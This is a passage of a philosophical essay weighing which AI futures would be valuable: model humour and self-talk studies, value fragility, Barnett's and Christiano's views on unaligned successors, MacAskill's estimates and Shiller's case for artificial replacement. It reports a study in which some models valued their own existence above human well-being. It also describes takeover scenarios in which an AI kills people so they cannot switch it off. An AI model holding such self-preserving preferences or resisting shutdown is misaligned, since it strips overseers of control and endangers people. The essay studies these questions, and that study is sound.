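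Models are mediocre judges of single jokes. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) compared model and human ratings of answers from *oogiri*, a Japanese game in which players improvise funny answers to a prompt. The correlation with human ratings of funniness was 0.27 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.22 for GPT-4.1 and 0.17 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The models gave high marks even to answers that had nothing to do with the prompt. People's ratings of funniness were most closely related to their ratings of empathy, while the models' were most closely related to novelty. The models may have learned that jokes are surprising but missed some of what makes a surprise funny to people.

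People do not agree much either. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people compared the same 60 pairs of machine-written jokes about news headlines, without knowing where the jokes came from. All three agreed on only 31.7% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected by chance. A model judge matched the human consensus on 58.3%. Models agree well with one another when the scores of many jokes are combined. In *HumorRank* (2026), two model judges ranked nine joke-writing systems and ordered 34 of the 36 possible pairs of systems the same way (a correlation of 0.889). This agreement does not show that the models share a sense of humour, since they could have learned the same standard from similar text.

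The gap between making and enjoying is even clearer with music. Music generators turn a written request into a song in seconds, and many people enjoy the songs. But a generator makes a song because somebody asked for one. On the bonding account, it would be more interesting if artificial agents made music for one another without a person asking.

The nearest thing to such a test is to connect two copies of a model and give them no task. In 2025 Anthropic reported that copies of Claude Opus 4 kept ending up in what it called a "spiritual bliss" state. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) recounts that more than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols with hardly any words. An Anthropic researcher said in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that, whatever the models began by discussing, by default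 they reached a natural stopping point, thanked each other and drifted into bliss.

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026, *Worldviews in Large Language Models*) tried this with seven models from several companies, running five 60-message conversations between copies of each model. Copies of Qwen3 235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached the spiritual or symbolic stage within the first half and stayed there. Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also decided which stage each conversation had reached, including those between its own copies, so the results depend partly on its judgement.

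Newer models favour different topics. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of 200 conversations per model, reports that the most common topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4, in about 72% of conversations, and performativity for Claude Opus 4.6, in about 46%. *Section 7* of the notes reports that Claude Mythos Preview talked most often about uncertainty, and that 55% of its conversations ended in loops about being unable to end. The most playful behaviour came from a different test, described in the notes' *Overview*. When a user repeatedly sent only the word "hi", the model made up long serial stories with recurring characters and ceremonies to mark milestones.

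These habits depend heavily on training. Ko and Geiping had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, and found that copies of one model settled into a style typical of that model whatever the topic. When they paired different models, some pulled their partners towards their own style, Claude Haiku especially strongly. This resembles the beginnings of manners and fashions. It is weaker evidence of friendship, since two copies that thank each other profusely may just be exaggerating a politeness that their developers trained into both.

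### Inheriting human tastes, and losing them

One reason to think AI systems will inherit these goods is that they learn from us. A language model is trained on an enormous number of jokes, lyrics and letters between friends before anyone trains it to be useful. If Atzil and Abramson are right that people learn music because they have good reason to, a mind without our ancestry could learn it too.

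Some of the human outlook does carry over to AI. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave models a questionnaire, also answered by 5,171 adults, about whether the world is good, safe, alive and enticing. A version of Llama 3.1 70B that had only learned to predict text fell slightly short of the human range on whether the world is enticing, but its other three scores were inside that range. AI systems might also keep what they inherit better than people do because, as Assadi points out, they need not age or die, and their owners could reset any that drifted. A dull model will also lose business to a funny one as long as the customers are people.

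On the opposite view, absorbing human culture is only the first stage. The version of Llama that Meta trained further to be helpful and safe scored well below the human range on belief that the world is good, safe and alive. Developers could cause this unintentionally while selecting for something else. If future systems worked mostly for other systems, nobody would pay for a pleasant manner, and small talk would be a waste. Bostrom added that pleasure and pain might also disappear if an advanced machine worked better with another source of motivation.

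The questionnaire results support this case less than they first appear to. The item closest to play is whether the world is enticing, meaning worth exploring and not dull, and the extra training made no significant difference to it. Claude Opus 5, one of the most advanced of the eight models in the main comparison, scored close to the human average on everything except whether the world is alive. So further training does not push models steadily away from us, at least while developers want people to like the models. In a world where the only customers were other workers, that condition would not hold, and even a perfectly inherited sense of humour would not last unless something protected it.

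### Changing what competition rewards

Bostrom considered and rejected trying to stop such workers from ever arising. New motives could come from growth, learning or combining old abilities in new ways, so a society would have to ban almost all change to be sure of preventing them. Some people alive today would also happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves. Instead, he proposed changing what competition rewards, by taxing the most efficient ways of working and subsidising minds that still enjoy things. Tireless machines could then go on doing useful jobs without displacing everyone else.

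He did not expect private spending to be enough. A million people might all want playful beings to exist in the distant future, but each would see that their own contribution made almost no difference and would spend the money on something else. The workers could also use their wealth to steal from the playful or to get laws passed in their own favour.

Suppose the government in the earlier example uses a tax to move half a percentage point of annual growth from the workers to the playful, so that both populations grow by 2.5% a year. After 500 years each has about 230 million members. The playful are more than eleven times as numerous as they would have been without the tax, but the two populations together number 460 million instead of 2.6 billion. If a neighbouring country starts out the same but has no such tax, the taxing country's share of their combined population falls from half to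 about 15% over the same period.

For this reason Bostrom thought that only a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a lasting alliance or even a self-enforcing shared moral code. With no outside rivals to overtake it, a singleton could adopt policies that slowed growth. He acknowledged that trying to create one might increase the risk of a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime.

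Assadi adds that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that one that lasted a million years would govern for only a small part of the time the earth has left. He discusses two alternatives. If defence became much easier than attack, a country could ignore its faster-growing neighbours. Rivals can also agree to restrain themselves. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and policed the system themselves. States also cooperated to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But the fishers could see who was in the wrong place, whereas a digital population that broke an agreement might double before anyone noticed. Assadi concludes that preventing this kind of loss may be intractable, or may increase other risks.

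Even a well-meaning world government would have to decide what to subsidise. If it paid for jokes or laughter, firms would mass-produce them. To spend the money well, its officials would have to be able to tell whether anyone was amused.

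## A superintelligence with aims unrelated to ours

Bostrom's workers give up music and friends because anyone who spends time on them loses out to competitors. A superintelligence could end both even if it had no rivals, because it wanted something else. The standard example is the *paperclip maximiser*, an imaginary AI that does whatever will lead to the most paperclips. It kills people without hating them, because their bodies contain useful atoms and they might try to switch it off. It turns the Earth into paperclips, then does the same to the stars.

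Paperclips stand for any goal unconnected to what people care about, and the worry is that training an AI might produce such a goal by accident. This future is a disaster on the survival-focused account because everyone dies, and on the culture-focused account because there is no music or friendship. On the welfare-focused account, whether it is a disaster depends on whether the AI, or anything it builds, has a good life.

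### Why one missing value might spoil the rest

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for more than twenty years, thinks an AI could ruin the future even if its values were very close to ours. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by something that has inherited human morality in detail, including the standards people use to revise it.

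His main example is boredom. A mind that had nearly every human value but didn't mind repetition might find the best experience available and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might want the feelings that people enjoy without caring what the feelings are about. It would feel that it had made a great discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third might make real discoveries but place no value on experience, so nobody would be there to enjoy them.

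*Complexity of Value*, a reference article on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes two claims. *Complexity of value* holds that no short list of rules captures what people care about. *Fragility of value* holds that losing even a small part of what people care about could lead to a future most of us would find unacceptable. The article compares this to dialling a telephone number with one wrong digit, which does not reach a person 90% similar to your friend.

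Value could be complex without being fragile, just as a curry with twenty ingredients may still be good without the cumin. For value to be fragile, some of its parts must be worth little without the others. Yudkowsky thought that there is more than one value whose loss would be fatal, but not that every loss would be.

Yudkowsky argued that an intelligent mind does not necessarily get bored, because trying new things is useful only up to a point. A newcomer to a city who cared only about the quality of each meal might try thirty restaurants to find the best one, but would then order the same dish there every night. People also want variety for its own sake, which Yudkowsky regarded as a quirk of human evolution. A paperclip maximiser would not come to see its goal as worthless and choose a better one. It would judge any change of goal by how many paperclips resulted, and a love of novelty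 would result in fewer.

Another article titled *Complexity of value* gives a reason to expect AI systems to have gaps in their values. A system that learns to find the truth about many different problems will probably do well on new ones, because the same methods of reasoning work nearly everywhere. But if what is good has no simple core, a system that behaves well in every situation its developers tested may still behave badly in an unfamiliar one.

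In Yudkowsky's examples, a single mind lacks one value entirely and controls everything. A mind that disliked repetition half as much as we do might only take longer to tire of a song. If a thousand AIs shared power and each lacked a different value, every value might survive somewhere. The argument therefore applies much more strongly to a single, very powerful AI than to a large number of AIs with different values.

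### Cosmopolitan values and an empty theatre

Yudkowsky wrote that he would be glad of a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures he could not begin to share. This counts against the objection that his view is parochial. The objection is that he seems to judge a future by whether humans would like it, although a civilisation of strange beings might find great meaning in goals that do not interest us.

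He and Nate Soares explain their position in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They care about the welfare of minds that run on transistors, even those that want nothing that humans want. They call their own values *cosmopolitan*, meaning that they include the flourishing of very different minds. They think that humanity should build a superintelligence one day, and that a future locked into the values of today's humans would be dystopian.

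Apart from the killing, they oppose an AI takeover because they expect few possible minds to be cosmopolitan. Soares explains that he prefers vanilla ice cream but also wants other people to have whatever flavour they enjoy. The second wish is more generous, but it is just as much a fact about him, and an AI will not have it automatically. Consciousness would not guarantee it either. In a story he tells, humans meet a horde of drones with a conscious queen and assume that she must respect other conscious beings. The drones explain that she would like to kill all the humans and use their resources.

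Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to the paradox of tolerance, the problem that a tolerant society may not last if it tolerates people who want to destroy it. A diverse civilisation could include a few beings that did not care about diversity, but it could not safely give one of them absolute power.

Soares wrote a parable for engineers who find it reassuring that a real AI would probably have more complicated goals than the paperclip maximiser. In it, an AI that began by predicting text becomes superintelligent and burns everyone on Earth for fuel, then does the same to the children of distant alien civilisations. It fills galaxies with puppet shows in which vaguely human figures act out exaggerated versions of something it picked up in training, never repeating a line. Nobody watches the shows, because the AI never had feelings and has long since had itself taken apart by unfeeling machines.

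The puppet shows are complex and never repeat, yet hardly anyone would think them worth a galaxy. That counts against the idea that complexity has much value by itself, and against any version of the culture-focused account on which art needs no audience. But the parable includes so many horrors that it is hard to know which one readers are reacting to, since the murders alone would be enough to repel them.

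Changing the details separates the three accounts better. Suppose humanity has already died out in a pandemic, the AI harms nobody, and trillions of conscious beings watch the shows with delight. Soares would presumably think this far better than the original, although no humans exist, so he does not hold the survival-focused account. Now suppose the audience watches the same five-minute show forever and loves it every time. Yudkowsky would think this loses nearly everything, for the same reason as in his boredom example, although it loses nothing if welfare is just pleasant feeling. His view therefore seems to be welfare-focused, with a demanding idea of a good life that has to include novelty, real discoveries and real friends. That idea includes much of what a culture-focused writer wants to preserve.

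### Barnett's defence of unaligned AI

Matthew Barnett, who has worked on forecasting AI progress, doubts that an AI with its own aims would produce a universe of paperclips with nobody in it, though he accepts that such a universe would be worthless. He addresses total utilitarians, who want the greatest total welfare regardless of who has it. If what matters is that conscious beings get what they want, he argues, it makes no difference in itself whether they want what humans want, so making AI share human aims would improve the future only if it led to more conscious beings or better lives.

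It might do so if aligned AIs were more likely to be conscious than unaligned ones, but Barnett sees little reason to expect that. A mind with strange goals can still have experiences, and he imagines a civilisation of paperclip makers who feel satisfaction at each new paperclip. People get satisfaction from luxury watches, which seem no worthier as a goal than paperclips. He also thinks consciousness is probably common among sophisticated minds. Octopuses are widely thought to be conscious, and their last common ancestor with humans was a simple flatworm that lived more than 500 million years ago. Consciousness may therefore have evolved more than once.

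Alignment might also help if humans wanted to fill the universe with happy beings and passed this wish on to their machines, but few humans are total utilitarians. Barnett points out that when people create large numbers of conscious creatures, they mostly do so for food. People also like to leave nature alone, whereas an AI without that preference might build data centres on protected land and run enormous numbers of contented minds in them. He expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their new wealth on themselves and their families. Whether their AI workers were conscious would then depend on which kind was cheaper, as it would in a world run by unaligned AIs.

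Barnett's other main point is that AI systems learn from human writing, which is full of ideas about what is valuable. He grants that a system could learn those ideas without caring about them, but he thinks its preferences are unlikely to be as arbitrary as a desire for paperclips.

He concludes that alignment work may be roughly neutral for a total utilitarian, and could turn out to be good or bad. He still sees value in it, because aligned AI would clearly benefit people who are alive now and want to stay alive. But he regards attachment to the human species, apart from the individuals in it, as a prejudice.

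### What his critics replied

Several critics objected to Barnett that if some future people or AIs set out to create as many wonderful lives as possible, they could design every detail for that purpose, and the satisfaction that ordinary workers and consumers happen to feel might be tiny by comparison. The value of the future would then depend on whether anyone with resources was trying to do good, even a small minority. Barnett answered that happiness counts just as much when someone pursues it selfishly. That is true, but a selfish being has no particular reason to create billions of others.

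Another critic used a simple model. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values that fit human moral concepts, and that humanity holds a thousand of them, including yours. An AI aligned with humanity as a whole would give your values a weight of 1 in 1,000. Suppose an unaligned AI holds *S* of the million sets, chosen at random and weighted equally. The chance that yours are among them is *S* in a million, and if they are, they get a weight of 1/*S*. Their expected weight is therefore one in a million, whatever *S* is. This is a thousand times less than the aligned AI would give them, so anyone who likes their own values should prefer the aligned AI.

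Barnett replied that the same reasoning would make people dread their grandchildren, because each generation also has new values. Utilitarianism, for example, hardly existed as a movement five hundred years ago. His critic accepted that some changes between generations would be bad, but expected future humans to have much more in common with people today than an AI would. Humans feel pleasure and pain and sympathise with others, which is probably part of why some of them become utilitarians. An AI might lack those feelings. Pain guides an animal's learning as it happens, whereas the usual training process adjusts a language model from outside and never gives the model its own score as an input.

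The model's result also depends on where the AI's values come from. If training on human writing means the AI draws its values from humanity's thousand rather than the whole million, your values get an expected weight of 1 in 1,000, the same as with the aligned AI. This was part of the disagreement between Barnett and his critics. He pictured systems that companies had trained hard to be kind and helpful but that ended up with some aims of their own. One critic thought such systems would be a partial success for alignment and might be fairly good successors.

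Even if AIs were conscious, their experiences might not be good. Barnett concentrated on what AIs would consume, but they might spend most of their time producing things and, like Bostrom's workers, might be most productive when anxious. For an observer who cares about welfare and agrees with Barnett that unaligned AIs may well be conscious, an AI civilisation could therefore contain more happiness than it otherwise would, but also more suffering.

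### How alien current models look

If training on human writing gives AI systems human values, today's language models ought to show signs of it. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether models have consistent preferences at all. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose repeatedly between pairs of them. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

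P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts a score into a probability using the normal distribution. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

This formula fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models were also less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. In the largest, fewer than 1% of the sets of three that Mazeika and colleagues sampled were circular. Some models valued their own existence above human well-being, even though their developers had trained them to be harmless assistants. Further training could change such preferences. When the researchers trained a model on the values of a citizens' assembly, its political bias fell, including in situations that the training had not covered.

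Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. They scored both the models and the people on ten values from a standard psychological theory, including power, tradition, kindness towards others, and stimulation (novelty and excitement). The table gives some distances from the average human answer.

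| Whose values | Distance from the human average |
|---|---|
| Average distance between people, for comparison | 0.527 |
| The rarest of five human types | 0.691 |
| Hunyuan 7B | 0.410 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 |

Most models were further from the human average than people typically are from one another, and they clustered tightly together. The commercial models most often resembled the rarest human type, which makes up about a tenth of humanity and scores high on stimulation, power and independence. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have a narrow set of values of their own, outside the range of human diversity. That conclusion is too sweeping for Claude Opus 4.6, which is closer to the human average than the rarest human type is as a group.

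This is some evidence against Barnett's view, because we might expect models that learned from everyone to land somewhere in the middle. Training after the first stage seems to matter a lot. It moved Qwen models almost straight towards the human average but moved early Llama models well off to one side. So human writing does not fully determine what a model ends up valuing.

But the values these models reported are nothing like an aim such as making paperclips. The survey could not have detected an aim that alien, because all ten values it measured are human ones. Stimulation ranked highest for nine of the twelve commercial models listed, which is almost the opposite of the mind without boredom that Yudkowsky imagined. Models may not act on the values they report, though, and copies of some models left to talk to each other have fallen into endless repetition. Soares's AI also learned from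 human text, and its puppets would presumably give very human answers to a questionnaire. These studies show what models choose when asked, which is weak evidence of what a far more capable system would do if nobody could stop it.

### When an unaligned AI would be a good successor

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, asked in 2018 which unaligned AIs people should be happy to see take over. He defines alignment narrowly, so that an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it misjudges what that is, for example by buying apples for someone who prefers oranges. An unaligned AI is pursuing something else, which might be good or terrible.

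Christiano called an AI a *good successor* if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If an aligned future is worth 1 and extinction 0, a good successor's future must be worth more than 0.9. He was thinking mainly of what the AI would do with the rest of the universe, not of what would happen to people on Earth. When he forced himself to guess, he said an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing at alignment, but he could imagine the figure falling to 0 or rising above 90%. On his central guess, a typical unaligned AI falls far short of the 0.9 threshold, although particular ones might pass it.

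Christiano warned against confusing whether an AI is a moral patient, so that mistreating it would be wrong, with whether it would be good for its preferences to shape the universe. A cruel person, for example, is a moral patient but has bad preferences. People who imagine AIs as humanity's children tend to answer both questions at once. Christiano thought it just as reasonable to compare AIs to companies, such as an automated PepsiCo that might spread through the galaxy maximising something like profit. He also worried that developers would soon be able to make AIs extremely good at winning sympathy, so that anyone who doubted them would look heartless.

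Yet Christiano believed that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. In his extreme example, we simulate a planet like Earth until evolution produces intelligent beings with a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then show them the real world and hand it over to them. These beings would be unaligned because they were not built to do what we want. But they would have arisen in much the same way as we did, and Christiano doubted that moral value depends on the fine details of a planet's history. If every civilisation handed over its world like this instead of risking extinction, each would receive another civilisation's world in return.

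Selfish civilisations would accept a new world but never give up their own. To exclude them, Christiano proposed testing the simulated beings first. We would hand over control only to a civilisation that would itself hand over control to other kind civilisations, and we would find out by simulating how its members and groups behaved when they faced the choice. If one civilisation in ten passed, we would need to run about ten simulations to find one. We also have a selfish reason to be kind, since we cannot rule out that somebody is testing us in a simulation.

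Christiano called all this insane and a hopelessly impractical way to build an AI. Others doubted that anyone could predict how aliens would behave, and beings who guessed they were in a simulation could pretend to be kind. Rerunning evolution would also repeat hundreds of millions of years of animals eating one another, which would matter a great deal to anyone focused on welfare. Still, the example shows that an AI could be unaligned in Christiano's sense without being anything like a paperclip maximiser.

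Even so, he thought people should strongly prefer an aligned AI to an unaligned one that would probably be a good successor. People could use an aligned AI to think for a thousand years about what makes life worth living, and could still hand the universe to very different beings if that seemed best. Giving control to an unaligned AI is probably irreversible. He saw good successors as a fallback in case alignment proves too difficult.

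Barnett argues that keeping the choice open is not neutral, because it leaves the decision to humans, whose values he sees as nothing special from a utilitarian point of view. People living today will die and lose control to their descendants in any case. He is right that the option is worth something only if whoever holds it would eventually choose well. But an unaligned AI would also have to choose well, and there would be no chance to correct it.

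### How narrow the target is

In a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, William MacAskill, Greaves's co-author on longtermism, and Fin Moorhouse ask whether humans would use the choice well. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), they argue that only a narrow range of futures is nearly as good as the best humanity could achieve. Even the "common-sense utopia" they imagine, with a hundred billion happy and free people, no war and very little animal suffering, could fall far short. It might treat digital minds as property, for example, or give them the vote and lose everything distinctively human once they formed a majority.

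MacAskill and Moorhouse explain this with a model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. Because the scores are multiplied, a single low one lowers the result much more than it would if they were averaged.

| Scores on five factors | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Four of 1 and one of 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
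| All 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Four of 1 and one of 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

If the five scores are random and independent, the expected value of the future is 1/32, or about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures score below about 0.034. The expected value is higher if the scores tend to rise and fall together, as they might in a society wise enough to get most things right. If all five scores were always equal, it would be 1/6.

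Multiplying the scores for different goods also makes more sense for some goods than for others. Consciousness may well be a factor that multiplies the rest, because plausibly nothing else is worth much if nobody is conscious. Music does not seem to work this way, since almost nobody would say that a happy civilisation had no value because it had no music, even though it would have lost something important.

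Some of the narrowness comes from scale. If twice the resources can produce twice the value, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because humanity could affect roughly 20 billion galaxies. Such a society would still be wonderful to live in. In a *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one need not be barren or hollow. Yudkowsky, by contrast, expects a future without human values to be dull and pointless by any standard we could recognise.

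People might hit a narrow target if they aimed at it. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse note that very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. They doubt that most people will come to agree about what is good, even with superintelligent advisers, since people with different starting values and ways of reflecting may end up further apart. They put more hope in a minority who care about getting it right and can trade with everyone else. MacAskill now thinks that if humanity survives, the future will on average be 5–10% as valuable as it could be, up from his earlier estimate of below 1%.

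The less we expect humanity to achieve, the less bad takeover by an unaligned AI looks by comparison. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill assigns roughly zero value to futures in which humans go extinct or misaligned AI takes over. In his example, the chance of such a catastrophe is 20%, and the future is otherwise worth 10% of the best possible one. Removing the risk would gain 20% of 10%, or 2% of the value of the best possible future. But if all the risk came from takeover, and the AI's future were worth 5%, the gain would be only 1%. If the AI's future were also worth 10%, removing the risk would gain nothing by this measure, although it would still save the life of everyone on Earth.

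Much therefore depends on whether the AI's future would be worth nothing. The flight example gives some support to MacAskill's assumption. If the best futures are a narrow target, an AI that is not aiming at them will almost certainly miss, whereas at least some humans will be trying. This argument would not apply to an AI that did aim at them, even if its idea of the good seemed strange to us. Forethought's newsletter summarises a case for following the advice of such AIs. It notes that human values will change enormously over long periods anyway, and suggests a deal in which today's values govern the region of space around us while distant regions go to whatever is most valuable. That could satisfy both people who want humanity to continue and those who want the most good overall. But a paperclip maximiser strong enough to take everything would have no reason to agree to it.

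## Artificial people with better lives take our place

In the last of the six futures, people give the world away rather than losing it to a paperclip maximiser. They build conscious artificial beings who fall in love, tell jokes and write novels, and whose lives are much better than ours. People then have fewer and fewer children until no humans are left. Nobody kills anyone. Welfare rises and culture continues, so welfare-focused and culture-focused writers have little to object to. Only defenders of the survival-focused account see this future as a great loss, and they have to explain what the loss is.

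### Shiller's argument

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that humanity should choose this future once it becomes possible. His argument has six premises and a conclusion:

1. We will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity for love.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the worst human traits, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
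3. Artificial beings could therefore have significantly better lives than humans, and would use resources more efficiently.
4. Land, energy and effort are limited, so whatever goes to sustaining humans cannot sustain these beings.
5. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
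6. Humanity could die out gradually and in relative comfort, so the cost to people already alive would be low.
7. Therefore, once such beings are possible, we should engineer our own extinction and devote our resources to them.

Shiller rules out forcing this on people, and his plan requires no suicides, since each generation could be much smaller than the one before. He claims only that stepping aside would be the good and decent thing to do, not that humanity has an obligation to do it. He thinks a right to reproductive freedom may entitle people to go on having natural children.

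Shiller defends premise 5 by comparing it with the widely accepted principle that we should not benefit ourselves by doing far greater harm to future generations. Most people think it wrong, for example, to keep heating the planet for profit. Yet a different policy would change who met whom and which children were born, so many of the people who suffer from a hotter planet would not otherwise have existed. No particular person ends up worse off than they would have been. Shiller infers that the duty not to harm future generations must be a duty not to choose the lower level of well-being, which is hard to distinguish from a duty to choose the higher one. He adds that most big decisions have some bad effects in the far future, so people who counted distant harms but not distant benefits could hardly do anything.

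The step from pollution to replacement is larger than this suggests, because humans inherit the planet under any climate policy but not if artificial people replace us. A farmer can feel bound to leave good soil for the next farmer without thinking he should leave the farm to whichever family would enjoy it most. Similarly, someone who sees duties to the future as duties within a continuing human community can condemn pollution and still reject replacement. Shiller would reply that this view assumes a preference for humans without justifying it.

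Premise 6 depends on psychology. Shiller sees no reason why the last humans must feel anguish, because they would have their artificial progeny for company. Danaher also expects people to find meaning in such heirs. But if Scheffler is right that a nonhuman successor would seem a poor substitute, life for the last few generations might be bleak. Replacement would then harm them too much to be justified by Shiller's own principle.

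Another philosopher, Dietrich, proposed this before Shiller, in *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007). He argued that evolution built the worst human behaviour into us, so education would not remove it, and that we should build machines with only our good qualities and let them replace us. He wanted the machines to keep art and science, and he took seriously an objection that they wouldn't. To keep them free of prejudice, we would give them a finished scientific outlook, so they would never have thought of thunder as Thor's hammer, only as a shock wave. That outlook might leave them without awe, and without awe they might create nothing. Dietrich answered that they would find awe in philosophical problems nobody can solve, such as why consciousness exists.

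That might be enough to make them philosophers, but a lot of art has little to do with awe. People write songs because a lover has left them and jokes because they can't stand their boss. Beings who were always healthy, loyal and emotionally stable would have less to sing and joke about.

### Imperfection, enhancement and diversity

Shiller considers a general version of this worry, that our flaws give our lives depth. He accepts that overcoming obstacles makes a life better, and that someone who always got what they wanted might be happy but have a meaningless life. But he thinks it very unlikely that humans happen to have exactly the right amount of misery. Nobody feels lucky to be prone to cancer, and parents don't teach their children to waste money so that they will appreciate solvency later. If some flaws improve a life, designers could include them, and could even build beings who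 look for romantic love and usually fail because of their own insecurities.

This answers the objection as far as welfare is concerned. But nobody is to blame for most human heartbreak, whereas the designers would have chosen how often these beings suffered it. A being who learned that somebody had given it a neurosis to make its life richer might reasonably resent the choice.

Shiller next considers the objection that we could improve humans instead. Medicine and genetics might cure our diseases and perhaps even our cruelty. Shiller replies that it will probably be easier to create artificial people from scratch, because our bodies did not evolve to be easy to repair. Even perfected humans would need food and a great deal of space, so the same resources would support fewer of them than artificial people.

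Writers who focus on human survival have little reason to accept this reply, because it shows only that improving humans would cost more than replacing them. People often spend more on restoring an old house than a new one would cost. These writers and Shiller disagree about whether humanity deserves the same treatment.

The last objection is that the world may be better for having humans, even if their lives are worse than others could be, just as it is better for having giant pandas. Shiller agrees that a planet full of identical artificial beings would have lost something. But designers could make artificial beings far more varied than humans, and humanity has destroyed a great deal of natural variety. He suggests that a large artificial population could use part of the Earth and return the rest to nature. This is hard to reconcile with one of his footnotes, where he finds it about as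 plausible that we should replace all animal life too, because wild animals suffer so much.

He also allows that a token number of humans could live on in small communities, for the sake of diversity. This changes his conclusion considerably, because if those communities last, humanity has not gone extinct, and the dispute is about how many humans there should be. Like the five thousand islanders imagined earlier, such communities would satisfy many survival-focused writers if they were secure, but their security would depend on the goodwill of far more numerous and capable neighbours. Shiller also suggests that it may be unfair to create worse-off beings just to add variety, which would count against keeping humans for the sake of diversity.

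Small human communities would probably survive if nobody used force. Some people would go on having children, and after several generations every living human would be descended from people who had chosen to continue. If those people passed on even part of their wish for human children, the population decline would slow and perhaps reverse.

Shiller accepts that readers may take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions, and he considers three objections. The first is that we can't create artificial minds, or could never know that we had. He calls this very reasonable, but notes that a better understanding of minds might one day remove the doubt, and the moral question would return. The second is that we owe little to future generations, which he considers an extreme view with few supporters. The third is that something about humanity is irreplaceable. The obvious candidate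 is that nature produced us without a plan, but Shiller finds it arbitrary to give this special importance.

### Keeping valuable things that already exist

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen offered a better reason for thinking humanity irreplaceable. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate this bias with Michelangelo's *David*. On Cohen's view, Michelangelo should have kept the statue even if he could have used its unique material to make an even more beautiful *Eve*.

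Cohen distinguished *particular value*, which a thing has as the particular valuable thing it is, from *personal value*, which it has because of its relation to someone. A bride's wedding dress may have a lot of personal value even if it is ugly. Cohen thought human beings have both kinds, because they are valuable creatures and "they are us". He would not have wanted genetic engineers to remove all our bad traits, because he saw some of them as part of the package we cherish.

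The bias has limits. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, expresses them with a formula. If an existing thing has value *x* and the bias in its favour is worth Δ(*x*), something of value *y* should replace it only if

*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*).

Suppose a human future is worth 100 and the bias 30. An artificial future worth 120 would not justify replacing us, but one worth 150 would. Shiller recommends replacement only when artificial lives would be significantly better, so he could accept Cohen's principle and insist that the gain is big enough. Cohen would still expect people to mourn what they had given up.

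Bader also finds a deeper problem, which is that the replacement becomes an existing valuable thing too once it exists. If people wrongly chose the artificial future worth 120, it would gain its own bias, which we can again put at 30, for a total of 150, compared with 130 for the human future. People ought therefore to dread the change beforehand and be glad of it afterwards. Bader thinks Cohen would have done better to say that existing things have a status we must respect, instead of giving them extra value.

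It is also unclear what Shiller's plan would destroy, since everyone now alive would live out their lives. Pugh and colleagues point out that future humans do not yet exist, so Cohen's bias can protect future generations only if humanity is itself an existing thing. One of Cohen's examples suggests that it is. He did not want All Souls College, in Oxford, to become a better research institution at the cost of its identity. If the college stopped electing fellows, no fellow would lose anything, but the college would end when the last fellow died. Humanity seems to be a continuing thing in at least the same sense.

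Cohen's view can therefore justify preserving humanity as well as forbidding murder, but it doesn't require preserving much of humanity. A college with a dozen fellows is still a college, so Shiller's token communities might be enough. Cohen also wanted All Souls to keep its identity but not to stay exactly the same, which leaves room for humans to change slowly.

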